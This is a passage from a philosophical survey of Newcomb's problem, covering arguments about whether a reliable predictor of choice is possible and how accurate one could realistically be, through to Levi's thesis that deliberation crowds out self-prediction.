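Scriven also replies to the complaint that he has simply assumed the chooser can do the opposite of what the predictor forecasts. In his example, somebody guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have predicted, so after ten rounds the chance that no guess matched is less than one in 1,000. This is good evidence that people can defy forecasts they hear, which Scriven calls a fairly trivial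 feat, but it is no evidence that they can work out forecasts they don't hear.

David Lewis, who later defended two-boxing, and Jane Shelby Richardson answered Scriven in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They point out that his argument needs both the predictor and the chooser to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that this predictor wasn't good enough. If the chooser runs out of time, she doesn't know which prediction to defy, and the predictor succeeds.

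But how much work each has to do depends on how much the other does. In a simple case, suppose each has to imitate the other's calculation, and the imitation always takes at least one step more than the original. If the chooser can do 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001, but then the chooser needs 1,002. No pair of numbers lets both of them finish. Lewis and Richardson use the name "Compatibility Premise" for the assumption that some pair does. They find no reason to accept it and regard Scriven's conclusion as a convincing reason to reject it.

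Without this premise, Scriven can show only that for any predictor there could be a chooser who defeats it. He wanted to show that there could be a single chooser who defeats every predictor, but this does not follow, just as the fact that every number has a larger one does not imply that there is a largest number.

A defender of Scriven might let the chooser postpone her decision until she has finished her calculation, however long that takes. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor may then take as long as it needs too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and Lewis and Richardson deny that an endless calculation is possible even in principle.

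This seems a sound reply to Scriven's general thesis, but Newcomb's problem gives the chooser an advantage that their symmetrical case does not. The predictor must finish its calculation before the boxes are ready, while she has plenty of time to think afterwards. If she had its data and program, she might be able to rerun the whole calculation and do the opposite of what it predicted, in which case the predictor could not get her choice right.

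However, the story doesn't give the chooser the predictor's data or program. At most she knows something about its method. Scriven himself allowed that a prediction can succeed when the chooser wrongly thinks she knows everything the predictor knows about her, so a single secret measurement might be enough. She also couldn't realistically rerun a detailed model of her own brain with pencil and paper. The predictor could also leave the box empty for anyone it expects to try, as Nozick's predictor does for people who toss coins.

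### Defiant devices in a deterministic world

A machine can defy predictions without free will or a mind. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if the prediction is red, it flashes green. Ismael notes that such a machine is easy to build and that determinism does not rule it out. A short computer program could do the same.

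This seems to contradict Laplace's 1814 claim that an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every particle could calculate the whole future. Suppose we ask this intelligence what the box will do, and make it type its answer into the box. Let P be its prediction and A the box's action. The prediction is correct only if P = A, but the box makes A the opposite of P. More knowledge and faster calculation can't help, because no prediction can satisfy both conditions. Yet if the world is deterministic, its earlier state settles which light will flash.

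Part of Ismael's explanation is that the prediction is one of the causes of the event. To work out what the box will do, the intelligence needs to know what it will itself type, and whatever it decides to type makes the answer wrong. An onlooker who sees the intelligence type "green" can confidently expect red. The intelligence can also confidently predict the color if it keeps its prediction away from the box.

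The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem works in the same way. A full box shows the chooser that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and a defiant chooser responds by taking both boxes. With an opaque box, the forecast affects how much money she gets but not her choice. The argument from defiant devices is therefore good, but it applies only to a predictor that must reveal its forecasts.

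Ismael also denies that any intelligence inside the universe could know enough to make Laplace's calculation. In Newton's physics, no list of past events determines the next one, because something missing from the list might interfere. The predictor would have to know that its list is complete, which no search can establish. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, but influences can still arrive from places the predictor could not yet have observed. To be certain what will happen here in an hour, it would need to know the present state of everything within a light-hour, more than a billion kilometres in every direction.

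This is a serious objection to a predictor who is certain to be right. Schmidt's dwarfs, who forecast a player's choice 24 hours ahead, would have to rule out surprises from anywhere within a light-day. But something arriving from beyond Jupiter is unlikely to change how many boxes a person takes. An ordinary forecaster can assume that no such surprise will affect the choice and almost always be right.

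### A regress in the description

Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson reject Newcomb's problem on the ground that nobody can understand it. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, claim that a full description of the chooser's situation would be infinitely long. They argue as follows:

1. If the chooser has no belief that the contents depend on a forecast, she has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. Taking both boxes is trivially correct, so this is not Newcomb's problem.
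2. In Newcomb's problem, then, she must believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take.
3. How many she will take *in what circumstances?* It must be circumstances in which she believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take.
4. This answer ends with the words that needed explaining, so the same question arises again, without end.

The regress would stop if "how many boxes she will take" meant "two boxes", but then she would believe the opaque box was empty, and taking both would again be trivial. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that the problem is ill-formed, regardless of the predictor's accuracy or method or the amount of money in the boxes.

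But we can understand a reference to an event without a full description of it. A museum might post this sign at its entrance: "We have guessed how many people will read this sign today." The guess is about people who will learn of it by reading the sign. Visitors understand this immediately, although we could ask "read *which* sign?" and start a similar regress. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast can be about what a particular person does in a particular room at noon on Tuesday, whatever she believes when she chooses.

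Maitzen and Wilson consider the objection that the chooser can ignore prediction and needs only to think the million likely given that she one-boxes and unlikely given that she two-boxes. They reply that the regress comes back. The probability of the million given one-boxing is the probability of both together divided by the probability of one-boxing, so it is undefined if the probability of one-boxing is zero. They say a rational chooser gives one-boxing zero probability until she accepts that the million is likely given one-boxing, but she can't accept that until she gives one-boxing some probability.

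This reply assumes that she is certain she will take both boxes before she has considered the evidence. Someone who has just heard the problem is more likely to be unsure, in which case the division is possible. She could also learn the predictor's accuracy from other people's results. If 900 out of 1,000 earlier one-boxers found the million, she can understand that figure without knowing how likely she is to take one box herself.

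They are right, though, that the predictor has to forecast the choice of someone who knows about the forecast. Suppose it built its record by predicting how many boxes people would take in a shop promotion they thought was a lottery. That record would be weak evidence of how well it predicts people who know about the predictor and have read Nozick. A description of Newcomb's problem should therefore say that earlier choosers knew what the present chooser knows.

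### Slezak's contradiction

Peter Slezak agrees that the problem is circular but thinks it is intelligible. In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), he compares it to the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", and argues that both are meaningful and paradoxical. In support he cites the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who late in life compared Newcomb problems to Escher's drawing of a staircase that always climbs yet returns to its starting point.

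Slezak's argument combines two statements:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together they imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose. This is a contradiction, but only the second statement is part of Newcomb's problem. The first describes the defiant chooser, who takes both boxes when the predictor forecasts one-boxing and one box when it forecasts two-boxing. When the box is opaque, she doesn't know the forecast, so she can't carry out this plan.

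A chooser who wants money also would not want to defy every prediction. Slezak may have in mind that the best outcome, $1,001,000, requires outwitting the predictor. But she gets that outcome only if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and she takes both boxes. If it forecasts two-boxing and she takes only the opaque box, she gets nothing. A two-boxer plans to take both boxes whatever the forecast, and this plan is consistent with a forecast of two-boxing.

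He also argues against the usual common-cause diagram. He says the brain state that matters is the one at the moment of decision. The predictor can't use that state without backward causation, and if it uses an earlier one, the decision might turn out differently. This is a fair point about perfect prediction, but for near-perfect prediction the two states need only be closely related. Somebody who buys a train ticket on Monday for a journey on Friday may change her mind, but the ticket is still excellent evidence that she will travel.

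Slezak then proposes a laboratory version of the problem. Scalp electrodes can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer could use this signal to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice, because the chooser is supposed to have time to think after the boxes are ready.

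The proposal also seems to undermine Slezak's main thesis. He says that the experiment would present the subject with exactly the same choice problem. If he is right and the experiment could be carried out, the problem contains no contradiction, because nothing contradictory can happen. Slezak could answer that the paradox arises in the subject's thinking, when she tries to use a forecast of her own decision as a reason for making it. That might be a difficulty for deliberation, but it doesn't show that the predictor is impossible.

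### Predicting everything and predicting one choice

Other limits on prediction apply whether or not the chooser is trying to defy the predictor. The physicist David Wolpert has proved several theorems about what he calls inference devices, a class that includes anything that observes, predicts or remembers. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) shows that these limits hold whatever the laws of physics are. He concludes that even in a universe without quantum mechanics or chaos, Laplace was wrong to think that enough knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction of the future.

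The first demon theorem, as *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) calls it, states that every device fails to infer something. In the proof, the device has to infer its own answer. A device that answers yes or no can't correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer isn't "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer is "no".

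A second device may be able to answer the question that defeats the first. But Wolpert's second theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable, roughly, if any setting of one can occur alongside any setting of the other. Suppose one device is set to answer "Will the other say 'yes'?" and the other to answer "Will the first say 'no'?" The first is right only if their answers match, and the second only if they differ, so they cannot both be right.

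The second theorem implies that Newcomb's predictor and chooser can't both be infallible about each other, but it doesn't determine which of them must fail. In Nozick's story the chooser doesn't know what the predictor has predicted, which the theorem permits. Lewis and Richardson reached a similar conclusion by counting steps of calculation, but Wolpert's proof doesn't depend on how fast either party calculates.

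The first theorem is even less of a threat. It shows that a device can't predict everything, and the example it supplies is the device's own output. The predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to answer one question, about somebody else. Wolpert compares his results to Turing's halting theorem, according to which no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers often know that a particular program will stop, and a predictor that fails on some questions could still answer the one in Newcomb's problem.

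Both theorems also concern answers that are guaranteed to be right, so neither rules out a predictor that is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) separately claims that the two standard calculations assume incompatible causal diagrams.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson investigates a more physical obstacle, "Knightian freedom", which is a kind of unpredictability that goes beyond chance. We can't say whether an atom with a 50% chance of decaying in the next hour will decay, but we know the odds. An event is unpredictable in the Knightian sense if even complete physical knowledge would not supply reliable odds. According to *Free Will* (2016), Aaronson likes Newcomb's problem because it connects free will with the inability to predict behaviour.

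The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any physical process that copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state exactly. Measuring the state and rebuilding it doesn't work either, because a measurement generally disturbs the state and reveals only part of it. If a person's choices sometimes depend on quantum states in her brain, a predictor couldn't copy her brain exactly and watch what the copy does, however advanced its scanner. It might not be able to predict her well if her choice depended on the details it failed to copy.

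The theorem is well established, but its application to people is speculative, and Aaronson says that he remains sceptical of the wider view he explores. The application depends on whether tiny quantum differences in the brain can grow large enough to change a decision. Even if they sometimes do, they may not affect the choice in Newcomb's problem. For example, a philosopher who has published arguments for two-boxing for thirty years will probably take both boxes, and a predictor can infer this from those publications.

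No-cloning may therefore prevent anyone from predicting every human choice perfectly. To conclude from Aaronson's suggestion that nobody could predict choices in Newcomb's problem well, we would need evidence that people's decisions between one box and two usually depend on details that can't be copied. If they depend on stable habits of reasoning, a rough copy of the person may be enough to predict them well.

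### Choosers who toss a coin

An easier way to be unpredictable is to decide at random, which Scriven recommends to contrapredictive people who can't work out the forecast. With n equally likely options, the predictor has one chance in n of being right, so someone who tosses a coin between two options defeats it half the time. If she could work out the forecast, she could do the opposite and defeat the predictor every time.

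Scriven notes that a quantum device is the safest way to randomise, since on the standard view its outcomes are unpredictable in principle. A predictor who knows the seed can predict a computer's pseudo-random numbers, which matters when the chooser is an AI model. Lewis and Richardson observe that randomising makes a person only as unpredictable as the best random device she can find.

Without a special rule, coin-tossers would be awkward for Newcomb's problem. If the box is full, someone who decides with a fair coin can expect $1,000,500, since she has an even chance of getting the extra $1,000. A biased coin could make the box more likely to be full. Suppose hers comes up "one box" 51% of the time and the predictor forecasts whichever choice is more likely. It fills the box, and her expected payout is $1,000,490. She does better than a reliable one-boxer, even though the predictor has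 only a 51% chance of being right about her.

Nozick closes this loophole by stipulating that coin-tossers find the box empty. A fair coin then brings her an expected $500, less than the $1,000 she would get by taking both boxes. The predictor has to foresee only that she will toss the coin, not how it will land.

The stipulation slightly changes what it means for the predictor to be accurate. A coin-tosser who ends up taking only the opaque box finds it empty, even though the predictor did not predict that she would take both. We should therefore apply R only to people who decide for themselves.

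A less drastic rule would also work. The predictor could fill the box with a probability equal to her chance of one-boxing. With the 51% coin, her expected payout is then 0.51 × $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,000, or $510,490. Every extra percentage point of one-boxing adds $9,990, so she does best by one-boxing for certain. An advantage of this rule is that it treats a slightly biased coin much like a fair one, whereas under Nozick's rule the predictor has to distinguish people who toss coins from people who are merely undecided.

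Neither rule should trouble a follower of CDT who already faces the boxes. She holds the contents fixed, so tossing a fair coin costs her $500 on average compared with taking both boxes, whether or not the million is there. But a random choice may be best in a special case Neal describes, where the predictor runs several imperfect simulations of the chooser.

Chance events in the brain might also influence decisions without anyone tossing a coin. If they do, even a predictor who knew everything about a person beforehand would sometimes be wrong. But the less chance influences the choice, the more accurate the predictor can be. Imagine 100 people, of whom 50 have a 90% chance of one-boxing and the other 50 have a 90% chance of two-boxing. On average, 45 people in the first group one-box, along with 5 in the second. A predictor that can tell the groups apart is right about 45 of the 50 one-boxers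 and 45 of the 50 two-boxers, so R is 0.9. In this example, R would fall to the threshold of 0.5005 only if each person's decision were almost as random as a fair coin toss.

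## How accurate a real predictor could be

Even if a predictor is possible in principle, it might be so far from anything real that nobody needs to decide how to respond to one. Ahmed raises this kind of objection in doubting that anyone will ever face a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Similarly, Bermúdez challenges others to describe one realistic case in full, after considering and rejecting all the real-life situations that other philosophers had offered as Newcomb problems.

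Neal took up this challenge in August 2026 with a predictor that uses biographical facts, simple measurements and statistics, all available today. It is often wrong, but an accuracy just above 0.5005 is enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. The harder part is ensuring that the chooser can rationally apply the predictor's accuracy to herself.

### What the chooser knows about herself

Suppose a predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. The people it gets wrong may have something in common. If it is very inaccurate for people who grew up in a fringe religion, and you are one of them, then 90% overstates how likely it is to be right about you.

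Neal rules out such cases by requiring that nothing the chooser knows about herself noticeably shift her probability that the forecast is right, given either choice. Ahmed similarly requires that the chooser have no evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from everyone else who ever faces the problem.

The more accurate a predictor is, the harder it is for a chooser to believe that she is an exception. If it is right about 99.99% of people, she would need a strong reason to think that she belongs to the other 0.01%. If it is right about 90%, she can suspect this much more easily. The predictors we could most easily build are the less accurate ones, so a chooser has the most reason to doubt that they are right about her.

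*The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a case that violates the condition. On a game show, an oracle called Cassandra interviews two contestants before they come on stage, and her forecasts are right 99% of the time. The first contestant, a single parent of three, takes only the opaque box and wins the million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy. When the host asks whether Cassandra knew she studied philosophy, the student replies that it was the only question Cassandra asked. She takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

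Viger and colleagues favour one-boxing and seem to be making fun of the student. But Neal points out that she can work out what is in the opaque box before she chooses. Her classmates have just scoffed at the first contestant, so she knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. Since Cassandra asked about nothing else, she must have forecast two-boxing. The student's probability that the forecast is right is therefore close to 1 if she takes both boxes and close to 0 if she takes one, so a follower of EDT would take both boxes too.

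Neal tries to repair the story by making the student new to philosophy after a career in military intelligence. She has no idea what other philosophy students think, and her classmates keep quiet. If she considers herself typical, her own choice is her best evidence of what philosophy students do, and so of what Cassandra forecast. But there may be so few former intelligence officers among philosophy students that Cassandra could be wrong about all of them and still be right 99% of the time. If the student thinks her background makes her unusual, the condition fails again.

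### Predicting from categories of people

Neal's own scheme relies on the observation that groups of people differ on average in almost everything, from their fondness for popcorn to their skill at backgammon. It would be a coincidence if they did not also differ in how often they one-box. The predictor proceeds as follows:

1. It sorts people into categories by combining several attributes. In one of Neal's examples, these are whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain volume above 1,300 cm³, which gives 16 categories.
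2. It samples the population to find out how common each category is.
3. It finds out how often the people in each category one-box.
4. It calculates how accurate its forecasts can be, given these figures.

The third step requires deception. People's answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what they would do with real money, so the predictor has to put a sample of people through what they believe is the real game. It tells them that its accuracy is, say, 0.8, and supports this with false evidence, such as bribed witnesses who claim to have played before. If their choices can be predicted with that accuracy, the predictor can truthfully claim it to later participants. If not, it starts again with a new sample and a lower figure. This process could in principle drive the accuracy down to 0.5, but Neal thinks that unlikely, because people have little reason to become less predictable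 as the claimed accuracy falls.

Here is one of his examples, scaled to 1,000 people:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Smaller category | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Both categories | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The obvious method is to forecast two-boxing for everyone in the larger category and one-boxing for everyone in the smaller one. The predictor then correctly forecasts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). To make the two rates equal, it can also forecast one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the larger category. It then correctly forecasts roughly 116 of the one-boxers and 654 of the two-boxers, or 77% of each group. With R at 0.77, a follower of EDT expects $770,000 from one-boxing and $231,000 from two-boxing.

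Accuracy can be higher if one-boxers are concentrated in a small part of the population. In another of Neal's examples, 10% of people belong to a category in which 40% one-box, and nobody outside it one-boxes. The best attainable accuracy is then 0.94. To reach it, the predictor must predict one-boxing for 94% of the category, although most of its members take both boxes.

Neal made up these proportions. The closest his paper comes to real data is an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992. After 40 people had answered several dozen questions about similar games, the experimenters told them that a computer program had analysed their answers and predicted their next choice. The experimenters also said that 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the larger prize, against 17% of two-boxers. Of the 40, 65% took one box.

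The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, as Neal says, because the researchers tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to choose it. Only 14 of the 40 took both boxes, and the stakes were around a dollar. But an accuracy of 0.6 would be enough for Newcomb's problem, and the result makes it easier to believe that a patient predictor could reach it.

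### When the condition holds

Suppose the chooser knows all the figures in the two-category example, including how the predictor forecasts for each category. If she also knows she belongs to the smaller category, she can be certain the million is there. If she knows she belongs to the larger one, her probability that it is there is 13.9%, whatever she does. In both cases her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so EDT and CDT no longer conflict.

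If she does not know her category, the condition holds, because she can regard herself as a random member of the 1,000. The predictor is right about 77% of those who one-box and 77% of those who two-box, so her probability that it is right about her is 77% whichever she chooses. She probably knows her height and birthplace, but most people do not know their brain volume or which variants of a gene they carry.

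The condition can also hold when she knows her category but not how people in it tend to choose. Her own choice is then evidence about how the others choose, and therefore about the forecast. Neal works out an example with R at 0.7 and two categories, assuming she starts by treating every possible proportion of one-boxers as equally likely. If the categories are the same size, her probability that the forecast is right is exactly 0.7, whichever choice she makes. If they contain 80% and 20% of the population, it is about 0.72 for a member of the larger category and 0.63 for a member of the smaller one.

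Stronger opinions about other people cause larger departures. In the worst of Neal's two-category examples, a member of the smaller category starts out expecting most people in both categories to take both boxes. Her probability that the forecast is right is 0.769 if she one-boxes but only 0.287 if she two-boxes. Neal rightly counts this as a failure of his condition. But on Lewis's rule, a follower of EDT one-boxes whenever the average of the two probabilities exceeds 0.5005. Here the average is 0.528, so the two theories still disagree. Meeting Neal's condition guarantees this conflict, which can remain even when the condition is violated by quite a lot.

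Private knowledge is the most serious threat. Neal adds a trait that the chooser knows about and the predictor ignores, such as whether she has read Nozick. In his example, knowing about the trait makes no difference if half of the population has it. If 80% have it, her probability that the forecast is right is about 0.73 if she has the trait and 0.56 if she doesn't. Real people know thousands of such things about themselves. A chooser who thinks of what seems an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes may doubt that the predictor could have allowed for it.

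Neal suggests that the predictor keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that traits rare in the whole population are common within them. He admits that this might not work with actual participants, but he claims that we can easily imagine it working without imagining anything fantastic. That seems enough to meet Bermúdez's challenge, which was to describe a case and explain the chooser's probabilities, not to run the experiment.

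A predictor needs little skill to meet this condition. Neal also describes an "impersonal" version in which the predictor makes the same forecast about everybody. Suppose adults in Toronto learn that either 80% or 20% of them one-box, but not which. The predictor knows which, and it fills every opaque box in the first case and none in the second. A chooser who thinks she is a typical Torontonian, and who considers the two cases equally likely, should be 80% confident that her choice matches the majority's, and therefore that the forecast is right, whichever choice she makes. This holds even though the predictor cannot tell one Torontonian from another. EDT favours one-boxing, yet no one-boxer does better than a two-boxer, because either every opaque box contains the million or none does.

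### Predicting from brain signals

Brain scans might seem a better basis for prediction than height and birthplace. In the best-known experiment, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) asked people to press a button with either the left or the right index finger, whenever they liked, and to report when they had decided. The researchers recorded their brain activity using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains, they then trained a program called a pattern classifier on scans from some decisions and tested it on others.

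*Free will debates* reports that changes in two regions in the frontal and cingulate cortex predicted the choice seven to ten seconds before the person was aware of making it. The parts of the brain that issue movement commands became slightly more active only about a second beforehand. The early signals predicted the choice correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Later work has not overturned the finding, but its meaning is disputed. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner. They concentrated on the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, where the first study had found the earliest information about the choice. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* suggests that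 seven to ten seconds may only be the limit of present scanners and statistics. The early activity might be a slight leaning towards one side, which the person usually but not always follows. *Free will debates* warns against assuming, as the press usually does, that this activity is the brain unconsciously making the decision.

A predictor only needs to detect a leaning, and 60% accuracy is above the threshold. But nobody has a reason to prefer the left button to the right one, so a slight leaning may be enough to decide which one they press. In Newcomb's problem, people have strong reasons on both sides and time to consider them, so a signal that predicts an idle button press may be no help in predicting what they will choose.

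Slezak's proposed predictor, which uses scalp electrodes, also has a timing problem. It relies on a result from the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to watch a clock, flex a wrist when they felt like it, and note when they felt the urge. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* reports that the urge came about 200 milliseconds before the movement, while a characteristic electrical signal began about 550 milliseconds before it. Slezak's computer would have roughly the 350 milliseconds between the signal and the urge.

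Neal's objection that this leaves the chooser too little time to think afterwards matters because, in Slezak's version, almost all of her deliberation comes before the forecast and helps to cause it. While she is still deliberating, the box's contents aren't settled, so even a follower of CDT has a reason to talk herself into one-boxing. Soon's ten seconds would not solve this, because the signal would still come at the end of her deliberation. A brain scan could support a genuine Newcomb problem only if it predicted the outcome of her deliberation before she deliberated.

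### Simulating the chooser

Neal argues that predicting correctly 99.99% of the time would require a detailed simulation of the chooser's thoughts. Statistical methods compare her with similar people, but the more detail the predictor takes into account, the fewer similar people there are. Nobody else has her exact pattern of connections between brain cells. To use such detail, the predictor has to know how brains work and simulate hers. It also has to simulate the room, since her choice could depend on whether a particular memory comes back to her or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation.

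A predictor could more easily be right about nearly everybody by inviting only people who have spent decades defending one choice in print. But they would know what it had predicted for them, as the philosophy student did. A single hidden gene that fixed almost everyone's choice would avoid this problem, but it is not a realistic account of how people decide. Neal's argument is therefore best read as a claim about near-perfect accuracy when choosers can't work out what was predicted for them, and that claim is plausible.

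In Neal's scenario, the predictor scans the chooser's brain and body, simulates the chooser faster than real time, and fills the opaque box if the simulated chooser takes only that box. Neal doubts that this would work for everyone. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and although he thinks a fairly good one is probably possible in principle, some people's choices may depend on details it would miss.

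Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On this view, a good enough simulation of the chooser is conscious and has the same thoughts as she does. So a chooser who knows how the predictor works cannot tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulation. Lewis proposed prediction by replica in 1979, but he did not consider that the person deliberating might be the replica.

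If she is the real chooser, the box is already full or empty and her choice can't affect what is in it, but if she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. The table shows what the real chooser receives in each case.

| Your situation | If you take only the opaque box | If you take both | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are real, and the simulation took one | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
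| You are real, and the simulation took both | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| You are the simulation, and the real chooser will take one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| You are the simulation, and the real chooser will take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither choice is better in every row, so the dominance argument no longer applies. Neal gives the chooser a probability of one half of being real. For a follower of CDT who cares about the real chooser's winnings, the expected gain from one-boxing is then:

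½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

The predictor's accuracy does not appear in this calculation, because the gain is the same whatever the other version of her does. EDT also favours one-boxing, by R × $999,000. When R is near 1, this is about twice the gain above, because a follower of EDT also counts her choice as evidence that the other version will one-box. The two theories no longer conflict.

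The probability does not have to be one half. If s is her probability of being the simulation, one-boxing has the higher expected value for a follower of CDT when s × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − s) × $1,000, that is, when s is greater than 1 in 1,001. The argument depends more on two other assumptions.

### Consciousness and whose money it is

Someone who rejects functionalism may say that the simulation only behaves as if it were conscious. On that view, the chooser knows that she is conscious and therefore real. Neal agrees that she should then treat the simulation like any other forecasting method, which for him means taking both boxes. But she must be very confident that functionalism is false. Suppose she gives functionalism a 1% probability, and thinks that if it is true she is equally likely to be real or simulated. Her probability of being the simulation is then 0.5%, about five times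 the threshold.

The simulated chooser must also be unable to tell that she is in a simulation. If she could notice flaws in it, she would know to take one box, while the real chooser, finding no flaws, would know to take both. The predictor would then fill the opaque box for people who take both, and would lose its accuracy.

The assumption that a simulated chooser would care about the real chooser's winnings is more doubtful. The simulation will presumably end soon after she chooses, so she can never spend any money herself and may have no reason to care what someone else receives. Neal considers a chooser who doesn't care. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, so she should decide as if she were real, and EDT and CDT conflict just as before.

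But Neal finds this indifference bizarre, because the simulated chooser has almost the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that she isn't the real one. He adds that we all change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about a strictly defined "me" would have no reason to care about her own future. Even slight concern for the real chooser is enough to justify one-boxing. If she is equally likely to be either version, she should one-box if, as the simulation, she would value a dollar for the real chooser at more than a thousandth of a dollar for herself.

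This reply doesn't quite settle the matter. My future self will have developed from me, but the real chooser does not develop from the simulated one. They are more like twins who share a past, and one can care about one's own future without caring how much money a twin has. Neal also requires that participants in a Newcomb problem have no interest in what other participants receive. His calculation depends on the simulated chooser caring what the real chooser receives, which violates this requirement if the real chooser counts as another participant, so the calculation works only if they count as the same person. What CDT recommends here therefore depends on a question about personal identity that decision theory does not answer.

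It is also unclear whether this is still Newcomb's problem, because the chooser is supposed to be sure that the predictor has already filled or emptied the box, and someone who may be the simulation can't be sure of that. Neal doesn't decide whether to require this certainty. He says that a Newcomb problem with very high accuracy is impossible if we require it, and that if we don't, the problem may be possible but both theories recommend one-boxing.

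### Which versions survive

Neal does not see how a perfect predictor could exist in the real world, and even if one did, a participant could hardly be certain that it was perfect. A near-perfect predictor is possible only if brains can be simulated well enough, and nobody knows whether they can. Even with such a predictor, EDT and CDT conflict only for a chooser who is almost certain that the simulation isn't conscious, or who cares almost nothing about the person it simulates.

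The version of Newcomb's problem with a modestly accurate predictor is still possible, because a predictor with an accuracy of 0.6 or 0.7 requires only money, patience and a willingness to lie to people. Ahmed may be right that nobody will ever face a predictor that is 90% accurate, since Neal's one example above that figure depends on invented proportions. Neal also expects cost and ethics to prevent anyone from building even a less accurate one.

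This is awkward for anyone who finds Newcomb's problem interesting because one-boxing seems obviously right when the predictor is hardly ever wrong. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60% accurate. Neal disagrees and expects that many people would still take one. If Nozick was right, people would find the most feasible versions of the problem the least puzzling.

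## Whether someone who knows she is predicted can still decide

Suppose Neal built one of his modest predictors, and it was right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. A participant who accepts these figures still seems to need an opinion about what she will probably choose before she can work out what the predictor probably forecast, but she is still trying to decide what to choose. Some philosophers think that nobody can decide on an act and forecast it at the same time, and that Newcomb's problem requires her to do both.

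This objection concerns the chooser's beliefs, so improving the predictor would not resolve it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) distinguishes the objection from the claim that no one could always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about her. The philosophers in this dispute can accept that other people predict her very well, but they disagree about what she can think about herself.

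### Deliberation and self-prediction

Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities, or degrees of confidence, for things under one's own control. Isaac Levi gave the idea its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, separates two versions:

- **Weak thesis:** while someone deliberates, every option is a serious possibility for her, so she is not certain which one she will take.
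- **Strong thesis:** while she deliberates, she should not assign any probability to taking a particular option.

The weak thesis is almost obviously true, since someone who is certain that she will order the soup has stopped choosing between soup and salad. The strong thesis is controversial, but it applies only to the choice she is making now. It still allows her to estimate how likely she is to order soup next week, or to predict what her friend will order.

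Spohn and Levi both argue that probabilities for your own choices would have no useful role in deliberation. When you decide whether to carry an umbrella, you need to consider how likely rain is and how much you would mind getting wet, but not how likely you are to carry the umbrella. James Joyce, who defends both causal decision theory and self-prediction, agrees that "I will probably do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

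### The betting argument

Levi's other argument starts from a standard measure of confidence, the highest price someone would pay for a bet. If you would pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, your probability of rain is 0.7. Suppose a woman choosing between tea and coffee prefers tea, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she has tea.

1. She can combine either drink with buying or refusing the ticket, so she now has four options.
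2. At any price below $10, her best option is to buy the ticket and have tea. She gets the drink she prefers and a sure profit.
3. Her highest price is therefore $10. If betting prices measure probability, she is certain that she will have tea.
4. By the weak thesis, coffee is then not one of her options.
5. The same reasoning removes every option that she would rationally reject, so principles of rational choice never have anything to rule out.

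Levi finds this conclusion unacceptable and blames the assumption that she assigns a probability to having tea. In his view, she could coherently assign one, but it would be idle because she couldn't use it to calculate the value of her options.

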